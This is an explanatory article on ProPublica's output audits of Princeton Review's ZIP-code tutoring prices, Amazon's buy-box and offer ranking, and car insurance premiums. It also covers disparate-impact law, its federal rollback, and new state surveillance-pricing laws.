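# Julia Angwin's ProPublica "Black Box" investigations of pricing algorithms

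## The investigations and how they tested hidden pricing systems

Between 2015 and 2017, Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom, investigated three commercial systems whose workings the companies kept secret. The first set The Princeton Review's prices for online SAT tutoring, which depended on the buyer's ZIP code. The second was the software Amazon uses to pick the seller whose offer a shopper sees first. The third was the set of formulas car insurers use to price policies by neighborhood. Angwin called such systems black boxes because outsiders can see their outputs, here prices or rankings, but not the data or formulas that produce them. The reporters therefore collected many outputs and looked for patterns.

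The tutoring and insurance stories are about racial disparities, while the Amazon story is about a marketplace operator that favors itself and the sellers who pay it.

### From Staples to car insurance

Angwin worked at The Wall Street Journal from 2000 to 2013 and led its investigative team on privacy. In December 2012 the Journal reported that Staples, the office-supply chain, was showing online customers different prices for the same goods based on their ZIP codes. Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, Jeremy Singer-Vine and Ashkan Soltani had the byline, but ProPublica's *What We Know About the Computer Formulas Making Decisions in Your Life* names Angwin among the staff behind the finding.

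The Journal's reporters checked Staples prices against population, local income, race and distance to a Staples store, among other things. The best predictor by far was the distance from the center of the ZIP code to a rival's store. This factor seemed to explain upward of 90% of the pricing pattern, according to the Journal passage reproduced in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013). Places with little competition tended to get higher prices, and many of them were rural or poor, so people in lower-income areas often saw higher prices even though Staples was apparently not measuring income. The companies in the Journal's story, which also included Home Depot and Discover, replied that physical stores vary their prices too and that the cost of doing business differs from place to place, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying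 prices, offers on user data*. The Princeton Review gave much the same answer three years later.

ProPublica published the tutoring story, *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*, on September 1, 2015. Angwin wrote it with Surya Mattu, an engineer by training who held fellowships at ProPublica and the research institute Data & Society, and Jeff Larson, ProPublica's data editor. Lauren Kirchner contributed. Larson, Mattu and Angwin's *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* described the method separately in the journal *Technology Science*. Four Harvard undergraduates made the discovery, and their paper, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues' *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, appeared in the same journal.

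A year later, on September 20, 2016, ProPublica published *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First, But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn't*, by Angwin and Mattu with research by Kirchner and Larson. All four also worked on *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk*, which ProPublica and Consumer Reports co-published in April 2017.

Strictly, the name "Black Box" belongs to "Breaking the Black Box", a series of explainers from the autumn of 2016 that combined text, video and tools for readers. Online Journalism Awards' *Breaking the Black Box* (2017) credits the series to Angwin, Terry Parris Jr., Larson, Mattu and Kirchner. The first installment covered what Facebook knows about its users. The second, *When Algorithms Decide What You Pay*, retold the tutoring story and added a ZIP code lookup. Others covered the headlines that news sites test on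 readers and how machines learn racial bias. The Amazon and insurance stories were part of ProPublica's wider reporting on algorithms, which also covered the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica published its insurance methodology under a third label, "Machine Bias". But Data & Society's *Julia Angwin*, a list of her publications, counts the insurance story as the one that completed the "Black Box series", and many readers have grouped the stories that way since.

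### The output audit

The stories all use output audits, in which reporters query a system many times and compare the answers, without access to its code. The tutoring case is the simplest example.

An auditor first chooses a product that should be the same for every buyer, so that differences in the product cannot explain differences in price. Vafa and colleagues chose The Princeton Review's cheapest package with a live online tutor, which included 24 hours of lessons.

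Next, the auditor changes one input and keeps everything else the same. The web address of the company's price page ended in the customer's ZIP code, so replacing those five digits brought up the quote for another area. Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that did this for 32,989 ZIP codes.

The program first saved every page to disk, then extracted the prices from the saved pages into a table. The students had already sampled prices in March 2015 and found the August results consistent with them, so a brief fluctuation or promotion is an unlikely explanation. ProPublica's reporters improved the students' program and gathered their own prices in July and August.

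A table of ZIP codes and prices has no information about residents, so an auditor has to join it to outside data. Larson and colleagues used census figures on race, income and education for ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs), the Census Bureau's approximation of postal ZIP codes.

Last comes the comparison of groups. Larson and colleagues began with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how the odds of a higher price change with one trait of an area while the others stay constant. It picked out income and the Asian share of the population as candidates for a closer look. They then calculated a rate ratio for each:

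$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{H_A / N_A}{H_B / N_B}$$

Here *N* is the number of people in a group and *H* is the number of them who live where the company quotes a higher price. If 30 of every 100 people in group A and 20 of every 100 in group B live in such areas, the ratio is 1.5. It would be 1 if the two groups were spread evenly over cheap and expensive areas. The ratio counts residents, most of whom never shopped for a tutor, so it measures who would get the higher quote if they asked.

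The other two audits needed changes to this plan. The Amazon question did not depend on shoppers living in different places, so ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Shopping Algorithm* describes using one simulated shopper to compare sellers across many products. For the insurance audit, the reporters got premiums from a data company. They also needed outside data on what insurers paid out in each area, because a higher premium proves little in a place where accidents cost more.

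| | Tutoring (2015) | Amazon (2016) | Car insurance (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | One online package | A Brooklyn shopper without Prime, Amazon's paid membership | A 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record |
| Varied | ZIP code | Product | ZIP code and insurer |
| Source of prices | The company's website | Amazon's product pages | Quadrant Information Services |
| Joined to | Census figures | Shipping costs | Claims payouts and census figures |
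| Compared | Asian and non-Asian residents; richer and poorer areas | Amazon and its paying sellers against other sellers | Minority and white areas with similar payouts |

An audit of this kind can firmly establish a pattern, since anyone with the same program could have repeated the queries. It can also rule out some innocent explanations. If Asian residents get higher quotes only because they live in richer areas, the gap should disappear among poorer areas, which an auditor can check with census data. But an audit cannot recover the formula. Even at Staples, where one factor explained nearly all the price differences, the Journal acknowledged that the company might be using others. And a price that correlates with race is no evidence that race went into the calculation, because in a segregated country any prices that vary by location will affect racial groups unevenly.

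Intent is even harder to establish. In October 2016, Robert Siegel of NPR asked Angwin whether someone at The Princeton Review might have noticed that there was money to be made from Asian immigrant families anxious about college. Angwin replied that she was not sure, according to WFAE's transcript, *ProPublica Reveals Discriminatory Pricing By Computer Algorithms*. "It's very hard to prove intent," she said. She had no evidence that the company meant to discriminate, but added that it might have. Of black boxes in general, she said, "We can really only look at the outputs." The students had been just as careful, writing of the prices, "We do not know why these prices differ, only that they do."

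As a remedy, Angwin proposed letting people see and dispute the data behind high-stakes algorithmic decisions about them, much as American rules already allow for credit scores. This would let individuals contest decisions, but it would not necessarily expose disparities between groups, which show up only when someone collects and compares thousands of decisions.

### Kinds of price discrimination

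Economists use the term "price discrimination" to mean selling the same good to different customers at different prices, and it does not imply prejudice. Vafa and colleagues set out the usual division into degrees. In first-degree discrimination, each buyer gets a personal price, ideally the most that buyer would pay. In second-degree discrimination, the price per unit falls as the order grows. In third-degree discrimination, the seller sorts buyers into groups, such as students or the elderly, and sets a price for each group. The seller must then keep the groups apart, which is not easy online, where a customer in a ZIP code with high prices might type in one with lower prices.

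Staples and The Princeton Review both set prices by the buyer's location, a practice called geographic pricing. This is third-degree price discrimination if buyers everywhere get the same product. The students assumed this was true of an online course. The Princeton Review disagreed, saying that its tutors typically live near the students they teach and that local tutoring rates vary.

Price discrimination is harder to identify in car insurance. Insurers sort drivers by area, but a policy costs more to provide where accidents are more frequent or expensive, so two policies with identical wording may not be the same good in the economic sense. The ProPublica audit examined the part of the price gap that claims costs could not explain, since only that part looks like price discrimination.

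Amazon doesn't fit the scheme well. Its free shipping on eligible orders of $49 or more had an element of second-degree pricing, but the story was about which seller's offer Amazon presented to shoppers.

### Disparate impact and its legal standing

A company's intent to discriminate matters a great deal in American law. The main exception is the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a rule or practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful without proof of intent if it burdens a protected group more than others.

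The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* According to a 2015 ProPublica explainer, the power company used intelligence tests and high school diplomas to decide whom to hire and promote. Both requirements favored white applicants and shut out many Black ones, and the company could not show that either had much to do with the jobs. The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, regardless of the company's intent.

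In later cases, the argument follows a fixed order, which *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes for employment. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer then answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. If this procedure had applied to tutoring, ProPublica's rate ratio would have been evidence for the first step, and the company's explanation about local costs would have been a response at the second. A court could also have demanded the cost figures that reporters were unable to get.

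The disparate impact doctrine did not apply to the tutoring prices. Courts and agencies have recognized it chiefly in employment, housing and credit. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court upheld its use in housing cases in 2015. Ordinary retail sales fall outside it, and setting prices by region is generally legal if there is no intent to discriminate by race. ProPublica overstated this limit in its tutoring story when it reported that the doctrine does not apply to the online world. Whether the doctrine applies depends on the kind of transaction. Lenders and employers are still covered when they make decisions through a website, and the tutoring course would have been exempt even if it had been sold in person. Car insurers are governed mainly by state laws against "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which use a different test. The doctrine also does not apply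 to Amazon's treatment of rival sellers, who are not a protected group.

Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order's central argument is that businesses can protect themselves from such claims only by monitoring the racial balance of their results, which leads them to treat people according to race. Supporters of the doctrine reply that discriminatory intent can seldom be proved and that a screening rule should have to measure what it is supposed to measure. Audits of algorithms intensify this disagreement because outsiders can examine only the results.

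The agencies followed, at different speeds:

- **Employment.** On September 15, 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators to close all pending charges that relied on disparate impact, Dorsey & Whitney (2025) reported. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines on the subject unconstitutional, and by October the commission had sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
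- **Federally funded programs.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act on December 10, 2025. Private plaintiffs had been unable to sue on this ground since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001.
- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on April 22, 2026 that deletes the "effects test" from its lending regulation and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records. The rule took effect on July 21. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other plaintiffs have sued to overturn it, but Consumer Finance Monitor notes that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and briefing runs until January 2027.
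- **Housing.** HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove the disparate-impact rule it had adopted in 2013. In August, when HUD (2026) put forward a further proposal on housing programs that receive its money, the January one was still not final.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases on August 7, 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Of all these agencies, it was the one whose remit came closest to something like tutoring prices.

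None of this repeals a statute. HUD's proposal would leave the meaning of the Fair Housing Act to the courts, where the 2015 ruling stands. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers, including from automated hiring tools, and that workers can bring their own suits. NFHA (2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider what role disparate-impact evidence should play in a dispute over school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

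## Test-prep prices that varied by ZIP code

In 2015 The Princeton Review, an American test-preparation company, sold three packages of online tutoring for the SAT, the college admissions test. Each included 24 hours with a live tutor, and customers had to type in a ZIP code before they could see a price. ProPublica collected these quotes that summer:

| Price level | Private | Master | Premier |
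|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $2,760 | $3,960 | $6,600 |
| Second | $3,000 | $4,320 | $7,200 |
| Third | $3,240 | $5,160 | $7,800 |
| Fourth | none | none | $8,400 |

The price levels followed large regions. The Premier package cost $8,400 throughout the New York City area, including Long Island. It cost $7,200 in much of California but $6,600 in San Diego. For Private, the cheapest package, Vafa and colleagues found that every ZIP code in 31 states had the lowest price. In Maine, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Vermont, every ZIP code had the highest. A few boundaries were odd. The small city of Binghamton, New York, had two ZIP codes at $2,760 and two at $3,000. Two customers who typed the same ZIP code would have seen the same price, because the system, unlike online advertising, did not build a profile of each visitor.

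### How the students found it

Christian Haigh, then a Harvard undergraduate, came across the prices while doing research for a class called "Data Science to Save the World". He had been checking whether hotel prices varied with where in the world he booked from, and found little. He then looked for websites that required a ZIP code, because he thought a company asking for one might be using it to discriminate.

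He and three fellow students then collected the price of the Private package across the country. The lowest price appeared in 74.2% of ZIP codes, the middle one in 18.1% and the highest in 7.7%. The average was $2,840, only $80 above the lowest price.

ProPublica credits the students with showing that higher prices went with higher incomes, but their paper contains no such test and leaves income and race to future work. One of its examples suggests the opposite, since Greenwich, Connecticut, with a median household income of $130,075, got the middle price, while every town in Maine got the highest.

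### ProPublica's analysis

Larson and colleagues examined who lived in the expensive areas. They focused on the Premier package, which had the widest range of prices, and matched its quotes to census data for 26,892 of the country's 33,144 ZCTAs. They left out the rest because the census figures were missing or had large sampling errors.

For the two traits that their regression had picked out, they calculated these rate ratios for the higher price levels:

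| Comparison | Rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Asian and non-Asian residents, all areas | 1.8 |
| Asian and non-Asian residents, areas below the national median income of $53,046 | 2.2 |
| Asian and non-Asian residents, areas above that median | 1.4 |
| Residents of areas with median income above $73,632 and residents of all other areas | 2.05 |

The $73,632 threshold is one standard deviation above the average for all ZCTAs, so the last row compares the richest areas with everywhere else.

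If income alone explained the Asian disparity, the two middle ratios should have been close to 1. Instead, the ratio fell only to 1.4 in the richer areas and rose to 2.2 in the poorer ones. Splitting areas into two income groups is a coarse control, and incomes vary a lot among areas above the median, so income may still explain some of the 1.4. It is much less likely to explain the 2.2.

Geography probably explains more. In one ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. The company charged its top price of $8,400 there, but it charged the same in the richest parts of Manhattan. Westminster, California, which was half Asian and had a below-average income, was also in a higher-price region. Houston was in one too, so a poor family there would have been quoted more than families in affluent Dallas neighborhoods, which got the lowest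 price. Low-income Asian families are concentrated in big, expensive metropolitan areas, while other low-income families are spread more widely, including in many places where the company charged its lowest price.

Because all of New York City had the top price, Larson and colleagues repeated the analysis without the city's ZCTAs. They reported that the results "remained consistent" but did not publish the new ratios. New York City alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole disparity, but a handful of expensive regions could have, since California, Houston and most of Illinois were still in the data.

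### What a ratio of 1.8 means

Readers can roughly check the main result from two numbers in ProPublica's story. Asian residents made up 4.9% of the US population and "more than 8 percent" of the population in higher-price areas. Call the first share *a* and the second *b*. If *N* people live in the country and *H* of them live in higher-price areas, then *aN* residents are Asian and *bH* of those live in higher-price areas. The corresponding numbers for everyone else are (1 − *a*)*N* and (1 − *b*)*H*. Dividing one group's rate by the other's gives

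$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{bH/(aN)}{(1-b)H/((1-a)N)} = \frac{b(1-a)}{a(1-b)}$$

The totals *H* and *N* cancel, so the two shares are enough to calculate the ratio. With *b* at exactly 8%, the ratio is 1.69. At 8.5% it is 1.80, which matches the published figure.

The ratio measures how often people would get a higher quote, but many readers have taken it to measure how much more they would pay. Even Sweeney's *Investigation Plan*, an academic proposal to repeat the study, states in its summary that Asians were likely to pay almost twice as much as other groups. The highest Premier price was only 27% above the lowest, and for the Private package the difference was 17%.

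The average difference between the groups was smaller still. If a quarter of Americans lived in higher-price areas, roughly in line with the company's statement that about 75% of the country gets its base price, a ratio of 1.8 would put about 43% of Asian residents in those areas, against 24% of everyone else. If all of those areas had the $8,400 price, the average Premier quote would be about $7,380 for Asian residents and $7,030 for others, a difference of about $350, or 5%.

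The 1.8 ratio compares Asian and non-Asian people across all areas, and it changed with income. ProPublica's story imprecisely described it as applying to customers in areas with many Asian residents, "regardless of income".

### The company's defense

The Princeton Review did not dispute the prices. In a statement reproduced in Business Insider's *The Princeton Review's pricing method has a terrible impact on Asians*, the company said that it set prices for entire cities, regions or states, based on the cost of doing business and local competition. It added that its expensive areas also had more journalists, finance workers and Democratic voters than the rest of the country. It argued that calling such "incidental differences in impact" discrimination misused the word.

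The statement is a fairly persuasive answer to the accusation of deliberate targeting. A company trying to overcharge Asian families would have had little reason to charge the top price for its Private package in Maine and Vermont, two of the whitest states, or to charge Flushing the same price as the rest of New York. But the statement doesn't refute the disparity ProPublica measured, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

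The claim about costs is harder to judge. The students had assumed that online customers everywhere draw on the same group of tutors. But a spokesperson told Business Insider that 95% of the company's tutoring took place in person and that it matched online customers with local tutors too, in case they wanted to meet. The Princeton Review's *Official Statement Regarding Pricing* says that families pay the same whether the tutor works "across the kitchen table or online". It also says that video lessons without an instructor have one national price, which fits the company's account because those lessons involve no local labor.

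Neither the students nor ProPublica had data on tutors' pay, rents or competitors' prices, so they could not test this. Controlling for region would not have helped much, because prices hardly varied between neighborhoods in the same region. Data on the cost of tutors in each region would have been more useful, because it could have shown whether prices followed that cost.

Costs may not fully explain the price differences. The company sold the packages as "24-hr Online Tutoring", so it could have given a student in Queens a tutor from a cheaper city. Local labor costs mattered only because it chose to use local tutors. Wages also don't easily explain some regional differences, such as San Diego's lower prices than the rest of California. Local competition, the company's second reason, might account for that, but charging more because rivals are weaker, rather than because costs are higher,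 is what economists call price discrimination.

### The plan to repeat the test

In November 2019 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who studies technology and public policy, proposed a new investigation. She thought the 2015 findings had received little attention because of a lawsuit that accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian applicants. The suit had nothing to do with tutoring, but people connected the two because the students were from Harvard. A court had ruled on the suit earlier that year, and the time seemed right to try again.

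By then the students' method of editing the web address no longer worked. The site now seemed to infer a visitor's location from the IP address, and a box asking for a ZIP code appeared only once during Sweeney's checks. The results were also inconsistent. In one check, two browsers on the same computer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed different prices for the same service. In another, connections from Cambridge and California showed the same price.

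Sweeney therefore suggested writing a program to visit the site through IP addresses around the country, or collecting a smaller sample by hand. This is harder than editing a web address, because the auditor needs a working connection in each place and must rule out cookies or browser settings as the cause of any differences.

### Would the new pricing laws apply?

Because disparate-impact law does not cover ordinary retail sales, a customer who objected to these prices in 2015 had little legal recourse. States have since begun to regulate "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set different prices for different customers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 state and federal bills on the practice in 2026. Most of them target prices based on individual profiles and do not clearly cover prices set by region.

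New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. A business that uses a customer's personal data in an algorithm to set a price must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" or risk a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. A ZIP code may count, even though thousands of people share it, because the website receives it from one identifiable visitor. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* gives a hotel rate that depends on the customer's ZIP code as an example of algorithmic pricing. However, the law covers only prices that fluctuate with conditions, and the tutoring company could reasonably argue that its fixed list of four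 regional prices does not.

The legislature passed a stricter bill, the One Fair Price Act, in early June 2026. It would replace the disclosure rule with a ban and raise penalties to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). She has until December 31 to act and may ask for changes (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

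Supporters have presented the bill as covering ZIP codes. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) quotes Attorney General Letitia James as saying that prices would no longer depend on a shopper's "web browsing history, income, race, or zip code". A law-firm summary, Regulatory Oversight's *New York Passes One Fair Price Act Banning Surveillance Pricing* (2026), also lists ZIP codes among the data covered.

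The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) does not mention test-prep prices. It excludes from personal data any location data that a consumer "affirmatively and knowingly" provides and that a business uses "to assess local supply and demand conditions". A ZIP code that a customer types into a price page, and that the company uses to reflect the local market for tutors, seems to fit that exclusion closely, so the 2015 system would probably have been legal under the bill. A site that infers location from an IP address, as The Princeton Review's seemed to do in 2019, would have a weaker claim to the exclusion, because the customer has not knowingly provided a location.

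The Princeton Review also said in 2015 that its pricing was "not determined by an algorithm". That argument would not hold under the bill, which counts any automated system that applies a set of rules as an algorithm, even if a person wrote the rules. A website that looks up a price by ZIP code would qualify.

The prospects are poorer elsewhere. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison and on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, which gives the later effective date for Connecticut. The California entry is based on *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* (Novak, 2026), and the Colorado entry is based on *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (Colorado Politics, 2026).

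| State | Status | Main scope | Regional tutoring prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since October 1, 2026 | Food from large stores and delivery services | Not covered |
| Connecticut | Takes effect July 1, 2027 | Ban for retailers of goods and delivery services; disclosure by other businesses | Outside the ban; disclosure possible |
| New Jersey | Takes effect August 1, 2027 | Groceries and household supplies | Not covered |
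| California | Bill missed its final vote on August 31, 2026 | Retailers, broadly defined | No law in force |
| Colorado | Governor vetoed the bill | Prices and wages set with "surveillance data" | No law in force |

Connecticut's disclosure rule is the most likely of these to apply, because it covers services as well as goods, and prices for a "group of consumers" as well as for one person. But a business need not disclose a "bona fide market price", and a tutoring company would presumably argue that its regional prices qualify. Colorado's bill might not have covered the practice even if the governor had signed it, because it defined surveillance data as information obtained by observation, inference or surveillance, and these customers typed in their ZIP codes themselves.

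Maryland's law comes closest to addressing racial disparities in pricing. It forbids covered food sellers to use data that identifies a protected characteristic, even by implication, if doing so denies a customer an advantage that others receive. A ZIP code where 70% of residents are Asian might count as such data. But the law also lets sellers charge different prices where costs, supply or demand differ by location, which is the defense The Princeton Review gave in 2015.

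## How Amazon chose and ranked sellers

In 2016, ProPublica examined the software Amazon used to choose and rank offers, which did not set outside sellers' prices. The software disadvantaged shoppers who placed small orders without Prime, which then cost $99 a year, and sellers outside Fulfilled by Amazon (FBA), a paid program in which Amazon stores and ships other companies' goods. ProPublica made no claim about race in the story.

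### The buy box and the comparison list

When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon puts one of them in the "buy box", the panel with the "add to cart" button, and most shoppers buy from that seller. Amazon kept the selection formula secret, though it told sellers that low prices, available stock, free shipping and good service ratings would improve their chances. In 2007 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told shareholders that the buy box went to the seller with the lowest price who had the item in stock and could deliver it. In 2016 a spokesman, Erik Fairleigh, told ProPublica that price was only one factor, alongside selection, customer service and "fast, free delivery".

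Shoppers could click through to compare offers in a list called "More Buying Choices". Amazon's American site described the default order as ascending "Price + Shipping". But Amazon left out the shipping charge only for its own offers and those of FBA sellers, so a shopper without Prime learned the full cost at checkout. The company's Canadian site disclosed that it ranked Amazon's own items this way. From February 2013 to December 2015, Amazon advertised the omission to prospective FBA sellers as "an edge when competing".

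Amazon may have chosen an expensive offer for the buy box because of its delivery or service. The list of offers had only one stated ranking rule, so a wrong order there is harder to excuse.

ProPublica's main example was Loctite super glue. Amazon's $7.80 offer had the buy box, but shipping added $6.51 at checkout, for a total of $14.31. A Texas retailer with a 95% satisfaction rating sold the same glue for $6.75 with free shipping. Amazon's offer ranked fifth on the comparison list and would have ranked 39th with shipping included.

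The second example was a self-tanning lotion. Beauty Bridge, a New Jersey cosmetics company, had the lowest price, yet Amazon held the buy box and ranked first in the list. The missing shipping charge cannot explain this, because Amazon's price was higher even without it. ProPublica did not explain the list position, and this is the only such case in the story.

GeekWire, a technology news site, tried the same thing with a wool blanket. The last two columns below show how much more Amazon's offer cost than the rival's:

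| Product | Amazon's price | With shipping | Rival's price, shipping free | Difference without Prime | Difference with Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loctite glue | $7.80 | $14.31 | $6.75 | +$7.56 | +$1.05 |
| Tanning lotion | $29.98 | $35.46 | $27.03 | +$8.43 | +$2.95 |
| Wool blanket | $15.56 | $23.17 | $17.99 | +$5.18 | −$2.43 |

Shipping accounts for most of the difference in every row. A Prime member would have saved money on Amazon's blanket and paid about a dollar more for its glue, which some people would accept for faster delivery.

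IBTimes UK's *Is Amazon really ripping off consumers* describes another check, in which reporters confirmed the Loctite result on the American site but found nothing similar on the British one.

### ProPublica's test

The reporters chose 250 bestselling products, from electronics to household supplies, and collected listings over several weeks in the summer of 2016. They left out e-books, movies and other goods without competing vendors or shipping costs. The program that simulated the Brooklyn shopper saved each product's main page and the pages listing other vendors, for a total of 6,973 listings, or about 28 per product. When a listing had no shipping price, the program added the item to the cart and went to checkout to find the charge. Every such listing came from Amazon or an FBA seller. The reporters collected each product's data in a single browsing session, so price changes between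 visits could not distort the comparison. They then added shipping to every offer and ranked the offers again.

They reported these main results:

- Amazon or an FBA seller held the buy box about three-quarters of the time, even when others had substantially cheaper offers.
- Leaving out shipping gave Amazon and FBA sellers a higher place on the comparison list in more than 80% of cases.
- When an offer won the buy box without being the cheapest, it came from Amazon or an FBA seller 94% of the time.

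The second result is the most solid, because it compares Amazon's list with the order stated on Amazon's label. The first is harder to interpret because ProPublica did not report what share of the listings came from Amazon and FBA sellers. If they made most of the offers, they would win most of the time even under a formula that didn't favor them.

The shipping omission may account for some of the 94% figure, which would make it weaker evidence of favoritism in the buy box. Suppose the buy-box formula also counted Amazon's shipping as free. An FBA offer at $10 would then beat an outside offer at $12 including shipping, and ProPublica, after adding $6 for Amazon's shipping, would record a win by a more expensive offer. Outside sellers' prices already included shipping, so they could hardly ever win that way. This was not the whole explanation, since Amazon won the buy box for both the lotion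 and the glue with a higher price even before shipping.

ProPublica's dollar figures are inconsistent. It reported an average gap of $7.88 between the buy-box offer and the cheapest one "for the 250 products we tested", which would add up to $1,970 for a customer who bought them all, but it put the extra cost at about $1,400. The reporters may have averaged only over products where the buy-box offer was not the cheapest. Dividing $1,400 by $7.88 gives about 178 products, or 71% of the sample, which is close to the three-quarters in the first result. Neither the published methodology nor the description of ProPublica's *Amazon Pricing Data* data set explains the difference. The data are free to download, so recalculating the average would probably settle the question.

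The $1,400 is also somewhat artificial, because it makes sense only for someone placing many small orders. ProPublica put it at nearly 20% of the cheapest total, which implies about $7,000 for the whole list, or $28 per product. A customer who bought everything at once would have passed the $49 threshold and paid no shipping on eligible items.

### Amazon's reply

Fairleigh declined to say why Amazon left out shipping costs only for itself and its paying partners. A few hours after publication, Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president, told GeekWire that nine out of ten items ordered "can ship for free", either through Prime or because the order exceeded $49. He said the sorting algorithms were designed for those orders.

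ProPublica's story had already conceded part of this, noting that the ranking was correct for Prime members and for people buying $49 or more in eligible items. In the follow-up *Amazon Defends Its Pricing Algorithm But Distorts Shipping Details*, Umansky pointed out that the new statement contradicted the "Price + Shipping" label. An Amazon spokesman replied, "There is no disparity," but there was one for shoppers facing a $6.51 shipping charge that the ranking ignored.

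Umansky also estimated that the remaining 10% of items represented billions of dollars in sales where customers did not see the best deal. That estimate is weak because items that miss free shipping come from small orders and so probably make up less than 10% of revenue, and Amazon may have had the best offer on many of them anyway. Amazon's statistic is also flawed because it counts only items people ordered. Some shoppers will have given up when they saw the shipping charge, and others will have added items or joined Prime to avoid it.

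The findings about the list and the 20% overpayment hold for the shoppers ProPublica simulated, despite Amazon's reply, but they cannot be extended to everyone else. ProPublica did not publish results for a Prime member, and judging by the table above, the differences would have been much smaller. The cases where Amazon won with a higher price before shipping also remain valid, though ProPublica did not report how many there were.

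Sellers also complained about the fees for Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA), which could come to 10% to 20% of sales, on top of Amazon's commission of 6% to 25%. Kate and Gokhan Erkavun, who own Beauty Bridge, had their own warehouse and did not want to pay for FBA. Their sales began to slip in 2011, when Amazon started selling cosmetics, and by 2014 were 30% below their 2010 peak. They joined FBA that year, and their sales recovered but their profits did not. BareBones WorkWear, a clothing retailer in Sacramento, instead removed nearly all its products from Amazon. These two examples are too few to show how common such experiences were.

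### Later research on the buy box

Raval (2021), in *Steering in One Click*, measured the preference that ProPublica had inferred. The November 2022 version of the paper uses data from the winter of 2020–21 on 833,667 products and about 3.5 million offers in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. Raval estimated a model of how Amazon picks the winner, in which each offer has a value *V*:

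$$V = \alpha + \beta\,(\log p - \log \bar{p}) + \gamma + \text{terms for stock and seller ratings} + \varepsilon$$

Here *p* is the offer's price and *p̄* is the product's average buy-box price over the past year. The number *γ* is zero for Amazon's own offers and takes one value for FBA sellers and another for sellers who ship their own orders. The last term, *ε*, covers randomness and factors missing from the data. The best offer has the highest probability of winning.

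Dividing *γ* by *β* converts the penalty into a price. Raval estimated *β* at −8.371 and *γ* at −1.239 for FBA sellers, and the equivalent price increase is

$$e^{\gamma/\beta} - 1 = e^{0.148} - 1 \approx 16\%$$

For sellers who ship their own goods, *γ* is −3.147 and the penalty is 46%, even for a hypothetical seller with a million ratings, all positive. Such a seller would have to charge about 31% less than Amazon to have an equal chance. In the United States alone, the penalties were 11.3% for FBA sellers and 52.4% for those who ship their own goods.

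Raval set shipping to zero for Amazon and FBA offers, as it would be for a Prime member, so the results account for Amazon's 2016 defense and still show a preference. The data did not include delivery speed, so part of the 46% penalty may reflect slower shipping. The 16% penalty is clearer evidence of favoritism because Amazon ships FBA goods the same way as its own. Part of both penalties comes from Amazon leaving the buy box empty when only outside sellers have offers. Without those products, the penalties fall from 16% to 10% and from 46% to 31%.

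When Raval simulated a buy box with no preference for Amazon's fulfillment, the share won by Amazon and FBA sellers fell by 10.6 percentage points, but the average buy-box price fell by only 0.6%. It fell by 2.1% for products where Amazon itself had been winning the buy box. These figures are far below ProPublica's 20%, partly because they exclude shipping charges and average over many products with a single seller. The simulation also held sellers' prices and shipping methods fixed, though sellers would probably change them in response.

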